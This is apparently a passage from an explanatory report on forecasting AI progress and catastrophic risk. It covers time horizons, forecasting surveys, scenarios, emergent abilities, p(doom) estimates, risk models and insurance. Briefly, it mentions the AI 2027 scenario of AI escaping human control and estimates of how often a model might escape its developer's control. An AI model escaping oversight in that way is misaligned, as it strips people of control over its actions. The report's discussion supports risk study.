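The same increase in horizon may also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could explain part of the faster growth after 2023, since GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes and that of Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, was an hour. It doesn't explain the growth since then, because the leading models were already well past 30 minutes.

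A project of several months is easier to divide among people than an hour of debugging, which requires remembering what has already been tried. Cotra suggests that many months-long projects are really collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle much larger projects by dividing them among themselves, and the horizon would rise sharply. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a project well may itself take months of skilled effort.

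### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, 421 people predicted the next year's AI progress in a survey by the AI Digest. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, compared their predictions with what happened.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
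| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These are good forecasts for a year of fast change, particularly on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The starting figures make some of them look a little more impressive than they were, because OpenAI announced its o3 model soon after the survey opened and reported 24 percent on FrontierMath. People who answered later therefore had a much better baseline to forecast from.

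The 20-point error on Cybench matters more for safety than the others. Some participants assumed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. Participants made a similar error about weapons. The median participant saw a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. Many had reasonably expected models to struggle to invent new threats, but had not expected them to give novices much useful help with known ones.

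The participants were mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, and half thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. They still underestimated revenue by almost half, and they overestimated public concern about AI. Those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the year about as accurately as those who expected them later, so accuracy over one year does not show whose view of the next decade is right.

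### Forecasts for 2026

Cotra came third in that survey. In January 2026, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her benchmark forecasts had been somewhat too high and her revenue forecast much too low. She predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40.

By early March, after the measurement for Opus 4.6, that already seemed too cautious. In "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)", a post for Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra guessed that by December agents would exceed 100 hours on tasks like METR's, if anyone could still measure it. The 40 hours reported in November is close to the top of her January range and well short of her March guess. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would grow to about 50 hours by the end of the year. METR had since added open-ended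 tasks that agents find harder, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the March guess. Even so, she probably revised her forecast too far in response to one surprising measurement with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

In January Cotra had also named ten less technical achievements, giving five an 80 percent chance of happening by the end of the year and the other five a 20 percent chance. She reviewed them in August, again for Planned Obsolescence (2026). Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Claude had finished two Pokémon games. Nobody had seen an AI organise a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether one could manage a child's birthday party. She concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead and event planning roughly on schedule. But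 she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. AI models also did much of the scoring.

Forecasters with other kinds of expertise have also underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI points to a study in which biology experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records in other areas, greatly underestimated how much AI could help with biological work. Cotra also underestimated AI companies' revenue. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined 17 billion dollars in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but they reached about 30.5 billion. Her median forecast for December 2026, published on Planned Obsolescence, was 110 billion, with a 20 percent chance of less than 60 billion and a 20 percent chance of more than 300 billion.

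Predicting faster progress in every forecast would be a mistaken way to correct for these underestimates, because bold forecasts naturally look good when scored after two years of rapid progress. The same forecasts would have looked much worse in a slower period.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

AI progress can also be slower than forecast, as it was with driverless cars. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Seven years later, in June 2026, a recall by Waymo, the leader in driverless cars, covered fewer than 4,000 vehicles. A car that drives well on almost every trip makes an impressive demonstration, but it takes much longer to get a car to handle rare situations, such as the flooded roads and school buses that caused problems for Waymo.

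A 50 percent time horizon does not measure that last part of the work. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 percent reliability, but only 25 minutes for 80 percent. If $\beta$ in METR's curve were 1, an agent with a 40-hour horizon at 50 percent would reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate, but a hospital that needs 99 percent reliability would still have to wait several doublings longer than the 50 percent horizon suggests.

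Some forecasts also predicted faster progress in language models than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, possibly reaching an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached about a quarter of that. METR's estimates passed eight hours in February 2026, about half a year later than the fast forecast.

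### Two scenarios of the future

A scenario describes a future as a year-by-year story, which forces the writer to work out how each development leads to the next. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, wrote one called "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He reviewed it with an interviewer in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026).

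Kokotajlo asked what people would do next with a model that predicts text well. He expected them to train it to hold conversations, then to write notes to itself while working on a problem, and then to work in groups that checked each other's answers. These groups, which he called "bureaucracies", closely resemble today's teams of agents. He also predicted that AI assistants would arrive in 2026 and that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots, but the number of chatbot users turned out to be higher.

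He was much less accurate about society. He expected AI propaganda to divide the internet until liberals and conservatives in the West used entirely separate technology. He also expected new chip factories to relieve the chip shortage by 2024, but most were late. Some of his technical details were wrong too, since companies trained agents on coding and mathematics problems rather than on games such as Diplomacy.

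This is still an impressive record, but it is hard to score because Kokotajlo gave few numbers or probabilities, and readers can choose which details to count. He has said that his predictions about chips were not quantitative enough to judge properly.

In April 2025 he published his next scenario, *AI 2027*, with Eli Lifland and others. It describes AI automating its own research and then escaping human control. This scenario was more precise than the last one, so people could find errors sooner. In August 2025 a commenter on the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that it required a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that month, when the best model scored about 75 percent. According to Epoch, the best score had reached only 80.9 percent by the end of the year.

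Progress later appeared to overtake the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put progress five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4 percent chance.

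They responded by moving their forecasts earlier. In August Kokotajlo had put the chance that AI would surpass human AI researchers before 2029 at 50 percent. By November all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. When a result had a probability below 4 percent under a model, there is good reason to question the model. There is also reason to check the result, since METR thought a speed-up as low as 1.3 times was plausible. Several of the simpler trends behind the new forecast rely on staff members' own reports of how much AI helps them, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that these reports may be too optimistic.

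### High scores and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, because they come with clear instructions and a program can check whether the agent succeeded. Developers can also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of ability clearly accelerated around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

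METR tested this in its November update with tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. These are only a few kinds of task, though they resemble the part of AI research that people still do.

In 2025, the best model scored 1.13 on RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches human experts. Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's tasks give clear feedback and rarely require doing several things at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A high score therefore also doesn't show that AI could automate AI research.

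Earlier work by METR also found that agents did worse on its messier tasks. Their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check. A program might pass every automatic test and still be too badly documented for colleagues to use. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so a model with a 40-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of only minutes in another job.

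OpenAI has measured how its agents perform on its own research. They completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help and 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model (Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had announced that the company had met its September target for building an "automated research intern", which could do tasks including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. Both can be true, because an agent may do some of these longer tasks well and still fail to complete about half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help.

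On those figures, OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on real tasks of two to four hours, while the best models do so on METR's tasks of about 40 hours, more than ten times as long. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap at 80 percent reliability. Naam estimated METR-style horizons from benchmark scores, and they were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal results suggested and 41 times as long as Google's. A different estimate, for the most capable models in September, was 133 times as long as OpenAI's results suggested. The ratio is not very precise, since it can change fourfold with the choice of comparison. Some of the tasks researchers give their agents may also be impossible, and if a quarter of all the tasks are, no agent can reach 80 percent. Still, every version of the comparison shows a large gap.

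Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends implied. A growing gap would matter more than its current size. If the horizon on real work is a tenth of the benchmark horizon and both double every 3.6 months, real work stays only about a year behind, but if the real-work horizon grows more slowly, the delay gets longer every month. Four months of data from one company is too little to tell which is happening.

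### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Time horizons and benchmark averages usually change gradually, but some individual abilities have improved suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collects dozens of tasks on which models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then did well. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8 percent of the time, and the one with 175 billion, 80 percent.

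*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose six models of increasing size each must give a ten-digit number. A model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. The chance of a correct answer is then $p^{10}$.

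| Model | Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.08% |
| B | 59% | 0.5% |
| C | 69% | 2.4% |
| D | 79% | 9.5% |
| E | 89% | 31% |
| F | 99% | 90% |

The share of correct digits rises by ten points with each model, but the share of correct answers stays near zero for three models and then jumps. On a test with 100 questions, model A would almost certainly score zero and model B probably would too, so testers would conclude that neither had the ability.

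Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic with GPT-3 models. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. With larger tests, they found that the smaller models sometimes got answers completely right. In a large public collection of tasks, more than 92 percent of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. They could also create apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

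This explains why many abilities look sudden, but the jumps can still be harmful. An account number with nine correct digits out of ten is useless for paying a bill. A cyberattack that needs ten successful steps in a row would follow the same arithmetic as the table, so an attacker would get almost nothing from model C and a dependable tool from model F. By measuring each step separately, testers could have seen the danger coming while complete attacks still almost always failed.

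### What later work found

Some jumps in performance remain after researchers change the scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss, which measures how badly they predict the next word in a text. On several tasks, models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. This happened even with scores that gave partial credit.

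Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because a model's choice depends on the probability it gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one. A model may become more confident in the right answer and still choose a wrong one, if its confidence in the wrong one grows faster. To forecast the score, researchers therefore also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change.

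Researchers have made progress in giving early warning of new abilities. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task they could not yet do. The extra training made the ability appear in weaker models than usual, and the researchers used that pattern to predict when it would appear in models without it. In some cases the prediction held for models trained with up to four times as much computing. This is useful, but Anthropic estimates that a fourfold increase takes only seven and a half months in a normal year.

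The dispute therefore only partly undermines Steinhardt's expectation that larger systems will behave in new ways. Better tests would have revealed many sudden abilities earlier, but researchers first have to know which ability to test for.

### Predictable averages and unpredictable abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that a model's overall performance can be easy to predict even when its particular abilities are not. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an example of each. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But on a task that involved judging whether a bet had been wise, regardless of its outcome, larger models had previously done worse than smaller ones, and GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed that trend.

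An average score can rise smoothly even if each ability arrives suddenly. Suppose a benchmark covers 100 skills, and a model will acquire each one all at once, in a random month during the next 100. The average score will rise by about one point a month. A forecaster who predicted a score of 50 percent after 50 months would have about a 95 percent chance of being within ten points, but would have almost no idea when the model would acquire any particular skill, such as finding flaws in a hospital's software.

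Real skills are not independent, so averages across them can also surprise people, as when o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 percent to 24 percent. But the example fits the survey for 2025 fairly well. Participants' forecasts were close on several broad benchmarks but seriously wrong about hacking and biological weapons, the abilities companies most need to prepare for.

### How much a forecast can help with preparation

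Horizons grow so quickly that even a large error in measuring one may change a forecast date by a fairly small amount. If METR's horizons are wrong by a factor of 2.3, the error is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of growth at the recent rate. The assumed rate of growth matters more over longer periods. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a 640-hour one requires four doublings, which would take 14 months at the recent rate and 28 months at the rate METR reported in March 2025. A company that needed 20 months to prepare a safeguard would be six months late at the recent rate and eight months early at the slower one.

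This record supports using capability thresholds for safeguards that take a few months to prepare. Forecasts that far ahead have been good enough to set a safety margin, provided that companies plan for the fastest plausible growth rather than the median forecast. Testers should also give partial credit for each step of a dangerous task, so that they notice progress before a model can complete all of it.

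Safeguards that take several years need an earlier start, because nobody has a good record of predicting particular abilities that far ahead. Benchmarks do exaggerate what AI can do at work, as people who prefer to study current systems argue, but it isn't safe to assume that this gap will last. The gap also gives less protection against uses such as cyberattacks, where an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

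Better records could narrow the disagreement within a couple of years. Each AI company could have people judge AI's results on a fixed sample of real tasks every quarter, then publish the success rate for each task length. If success on real work kept rising as fast as METR's time horizon, forecasters could estimate one from the other by adding a delay. If it rose much more slowly, there would be a stronger case that we have time to respond. Before each major release, forecasters could also predict the average benchmark score and record the probability that the model will have each dangerous ability on a published list. After ten or so releases, their records would show how much worse they were at predicting specific abilities than average scores, and how much extra margin companies should leave for those abilities.

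## Estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened

People can now check past forecasts of AI's abilities, but nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, because none has happened. People still estimate the chance of one. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade.

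People in the industry call an estimate of this chance a p(doom), short for the probability of doom. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but most other people hear a safety warning, as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave those odds for its next generation of aircraft. Gold's *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) objects that the public will also mistake the number for an expert estimate.

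Researchers have three main ways to get a better-supported estimate. They can ask many forecasters the same precise question, ask AI models, or combine the probabilities of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe.

### What a p(doom) refers to

Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, when asked for his p(doom) at a conference in September 2025, said he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". He did not give a date or say what would count as going badly. Three months earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had put his estimate at 10 to 25 percent and defined p(doom) as the chance that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. A summary of a June 2026 interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), gives the same range for "civilizational collapse".

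These are different events. Most people might survive a collapse, and a permanent dictatorship could be terrible without causing collapse or extinction. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites the September 2025 report for an estimate of the chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which is more specific than what Amodei said.

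Hubinger's claim included a definition and a deadline, but it was still misreported. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) criticises the number for sounding more scientific than it is, but at one point gives the deadline as 2030, about six years too early. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, estimates the chance at 10 to 20 percent, but told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

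### Asking forecasters the same question

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to improve on separate guesses. It ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and brought together superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI and nuclear war. They debated in teams and competed for prizes. Some questions looked as far ahead as 2100, too late to award prizes for accuracy, so on long-run questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. This encourages participants to think carefully about other people's reasons, but it cannot penalise a mistake that everyone shares.

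The organisers hoped that the experts and superforecasters would converge, but they did not. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says, "No amount of discussion could change minds on either side." The median AI expert gave a 5 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2050, while the median superforecaster gave 0.73 percent. For 2030, the experts' estimate was 35 times the superforecasters'.

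The experts knew more about AI, but people who choose to study a danger may already have been worried about it. Other people's estimates may also have influenced their answers. The background material included seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5 percent.

A later project brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected even the best question to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point, so most of their disagreement was about what would happen after 2030.

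The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a larger group repeatedly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026, the panel's median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe a 0.3 percent chance by 2030 and a 2 percent chance by 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines such a catastrophe as one in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end, with AI as the direct cause. Today that would mean over 800 million deaths. By comparison, the Second World War killed roughly 3 percent of the world's population.

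The definition excludes much of what people mean by doom. An AI that took control of every government without killing anyone would not count, nor would an epidemic that killed 400 million people. Amodei may have had a much broader set of outcomes in mind, so the panel's 2 percent does not contradict his 25 percent. It does conflict with Hubinger's estimate, which is more than five times as high even though he was estimating the chance of extinction, a narrower event, by a deadline about 14 years earlier.

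Different definitions probably also explain why another survey's estimates were much higher. Scribner reports that experts surveyed by MIT and the University of Queensland gave a 21.5 percent chance of "catastrophic harm" from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030. That is about 70 times the panel's figure for 2030, too large a gap to attribute to the choice of experts without first checking how each survey defined a catastrophe.

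The panel's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. If AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gave a 1 percent chance of catastrophe by 2050. If by 2030 it could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the figure was 5 percent. Suppose these were the only two possibilities. An expert who thought rapid progress had a 25 percent chance would then put the overall risk at

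$$0.25 \times 5\% + 0.75 \times 1\% = 2\%$$

An expert who raised the chance of rapid progress to 80 percent, and changed nothing else, would have to raise their risk estimate to 4.2 percent. Actual progress could fall between the two scenarios, and the medians of separate answers need not be consistent with each other. Still, anyone who has underestimated AI progress should check whether their risk estimate contains the same mistake.

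### Asking AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute launched an automated version in September 2026. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with no more than one from each family. Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of the four models' probabilities.

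On 10 September, AIRO put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within 12 months at 0.01 percent, with a catastrophe again defined as one that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Its longer-term forecasts were closer to those of the tournament's AI experts than to the current panel's.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
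| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The models' estimates also differed from one another. For 2050, the estimate from Anthropic's Opus 5 was 1.5 percent and the estimate from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 7.5 percent. All four models at the launch came from those two companies, and models from the same company share more of their errors. The models can also read human forecasts on the web, so they may agree with the 2022 experts partly because they are repeating those forecasts.

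Success at forecasting ordinary questions shows little about whether a model can estimate tiny probabilities. This weakens the best argument for trusting AIRO, which is that models have become good at forecasting in general. In July 2026, one matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test. But the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, barely penalizes exaggerating a tiny probability. It squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. If an event has a 0.01 percent chance and a forecaster says 1 percent, the forecast is a hundred times too high, but the expected score worsens by only about 0.0001, so a forecaster could make the same error on every rare event and still rank among the best.

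Waiting does not help much either. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 25 percent chance by 2050, another gives it 2 percent, and a reader considers them equally likely to be right. If no catastrophe happens by 2050, the reader should raise the chance that the second forecaster was right from 50 percent to only 57. Four years without a catastrophe would provide almost no evidence about whether AIRO's 0.47 percent or the panel's 0.3 percent was the better estimate for 2030.

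Some of AIRO's other forecasts can be checked sooner. It predicted that the leading score on Epoch AI's index would be 176 on 10 March 2027, and it forecasts harm from cyberattacks, epidemics and misaligned AI at several levels of severity. We can also check whether its forecasts are consistent with each other. For example, an AI-caused catastrophe cannot be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. AIRO's forecasts for 2050 pass this test, at 6 percent for an AI-caused catastrophe and 8.5 percent for one from any cause. Passing rules out only one kind of error, since forecasts that were all ten times too high would also pass.

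### Building the number from steps

A risk model replaces one large guess with smaller questions, some of which people can answer with evidence. Regulators increasingly expect AI companies to assess risks to society, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has settled what a rigorous model should look like. The paper, which SaferAI published after a workshop with 22 experts, compares two leading proposals. One estimates risk scenario by scenario. The other sets thresholds using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it.

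Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups a year attack a bank's payment system. To succeed, a group has to find a flaw, get through it undetected, and then stop payments for a week. Half the groups have an AI model that is good at hacking. These groups find a flaw 50 percent of the time and get through it 35 percent of the time. The other groups find a flaw 10 percent of the time and get through it 5 percent of the time. Once inside, either kind of group stops payments one time in 20.

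Groups that are good at the first step of an attack are also good at the second, so the chance of getting inside has to be worked out separately for each kind of group. The results are 17.5 percent and 0.5 percent, which average 9 percent, so the bank would expect to lose its payment system about once every 11 years. Multiplying the average chances for the two steps, 30 percent and 20 percent, gives only 6 percent, or one loss about every 17 years. Including who has the AI in the network avoids this error, because it affects both steps.

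The bank can also work backwards through the network from the risk it will accept. If it will accept one such loss every 20 years, the share of attackers with the hacking model has to stay below about 26 percent. Outsiders can examine and dispute the reasoning behind a threshold set this way.

Multiplying the estimated rates also multiplies their errors. If all three rates are too low by a factor of three, the result is too low by a factor of 27. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the typical combined error would be closer to a factor of seven. But one wrong assumption can easily affect every step.

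Many of the steps still depend on opinion. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A laboratory can measure whether a model passes that test, but the fivefold increase in risk is the experts' judgment. Jackson and colleagues list validation among the field's open problems, and hope that independent evaluators and institutions that keep the risk models up to date will help.

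### Scenarios and insurers

A risk model also omits any disaster its builders did not think of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the central problem. It sorts catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". It also warns of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

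Carpenter and colleagues propose moving events from the third category to the second as quickly as possible. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who acts at each stage and what could have prevented it. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost. The agency combines their estimates with any news of real events, publishes the result and starts on another story. Under the proposal, the writers and underwriters work independently, presumably so that nobody has to judge how plausible their own story is.

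Their starting point is a standard formula from insurance:

$$X(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

Here $N(t)$ is the number of catastrophes up to time $t$, $Z_i$ is the loss from the $i$-th catastrophe, and $X(t)$ is the total loss up to time $t$. If underwriters gave one imagined disaster a 1 in 200 chance each year and a cost of $40 billion, its expected cost would be $200 million a year. Another with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and a cost of $300 billion would add $300 million a year. An analyst who used only past events would have estimated both expected costs at zero, because neither disaster has happened.

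The model for this scheme is a US government programme created in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers must offer terrorism coverage to certain businesses, and the government pays most of the losses above a set level. Since 2016, the Treasury has held an annual "data call", in which it describes an attack that has never happened and asks insurers what it would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb spread radioactive caesium in Atlanta, and the Treasury specified the street corner, the time of day and the wind direction. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crashed a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attacked a cloud provider.

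*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes the same exercise for AI. All but small insurers have had to take part in the terrorism data call since 2017, and at least 90 percent respond. The whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. The US now has a working market for terrorism insurance, though many people thought in the autumn of 2001 that insuring against terrorism was hopeless.

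The comparison is good evidence that institutions can prepare for events outside their experience. It is weaker evidence that they can estimate the probability of such events, because insurers responding to the data call mainly estimate losses. They know what buildings and equipment are worth, and they can use that knowledge for an AI disaster that damages the same property. They have no similar knowledge of how often an AI model would escape its developer's control, which *Dark Speculation* also estimates.

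Detailed stories can also make underwriters overestimate the chance of a catastrophe. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true, but often easier to believe. In the 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that US-Soviet relations would then break down. They asked others how likely a breakdown was for any reason. The first group gave the higher probability. An explosion at one exact street corner is almost impossible, so underwriters also have to decide how many similar explosions the story stands for. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to reduce excessive alarm, because people must put a probability on implausible stories. The exercise could test this by giving some underwriters the full story and others a single sentence.

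Insurers' behaviour shows that they are far from pricing such events. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns that its policies may not cover the scale of harm from an AI incident, Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a national database of AI incidents to supply the missing data on the frequency and size of losses. Such a database would help with ordinary accidents first. After a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, there might be no functioning insurers to pay claims.

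### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these probabilities. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory, or personal judgment. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from past impacts and the laws of motion. Nobody has a comparable set of past AI catastrophes, and no theory predicts how often they should happen. That leaves personal judgment, which they regard as a feeling expressed as a number. They add that a government must give people reasons they can examine when it restricts their freedom, and that a survey median does not provide such reasons.

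The record so far supports much of this. Careful groups working from the same definition have disagreed by a factor of 35, and no scoring method can show which was right. A rule that took effect at a 1 percent chance of catastrophe by 2050 would apply under the estimates from AIRO and the panel, but not under those from the 2022 superforecasters.

One reply is that governments have to judge how large the risk is, whether or not they write down an estimate. Officials who leave AI unregulated because the risk is unproven are acting as if it were small enough to accept. Publishing an estimate doesn't make it accurate, but it at least lets other people see the assumption and argue with it, which is a good reason to publish.

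Comparisons between forecasts may also be more reliable than the forecasts themselves. If the panel's experts overestimate the chance of every catastrophe tenfold, their forecasts for slow and rapid progress are both wrong, but the fivefold ratio between them is unaffected. An official choosing between two policies could use that ratio without trusting either forecast. The ratio could still be wrong, but only if the experts misjudged the two scenarios by different factors.

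*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) goes much further and proposes using forecasts to trigger regulation. An outside body would run AI forecasters with access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters would estimate the chance of particular disasters, such as a biological attack after a model's release, over the next one to twelve months. This access could improve the forecasts, and the short deadlines would let people check many forecasts of lesser events against what happened. Nobody could check the disaster forecasts in the same way, so a developer could fairly object if a 1 percent estimate blocked a release that a 0.5 percent estimate would have allowed.

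Narayanan does not object to expert forecasting in general. He co-wrote the panel's founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Many of the panel's questions concern AI progress and its economic effects, and experts' forecasts about these can be proved wrong within a few years.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A risk can also be larger than it looks because the estimate of it is unreliable. *Probing the Improbable* (2010), by the philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg, considers arguments that a disaster is extremely unlikely, such as those about whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. If a scientist calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, that is the probability assuming the calculation is sound, and the reader also has to allow for the chance that it isn't.

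Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the event that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the disaster would have a one-in-a-thousand chance if it were. The total is

$$10^{-9}\times 0.999+10^{-3}\times 10^{-3}\approx 10^{-6}$$

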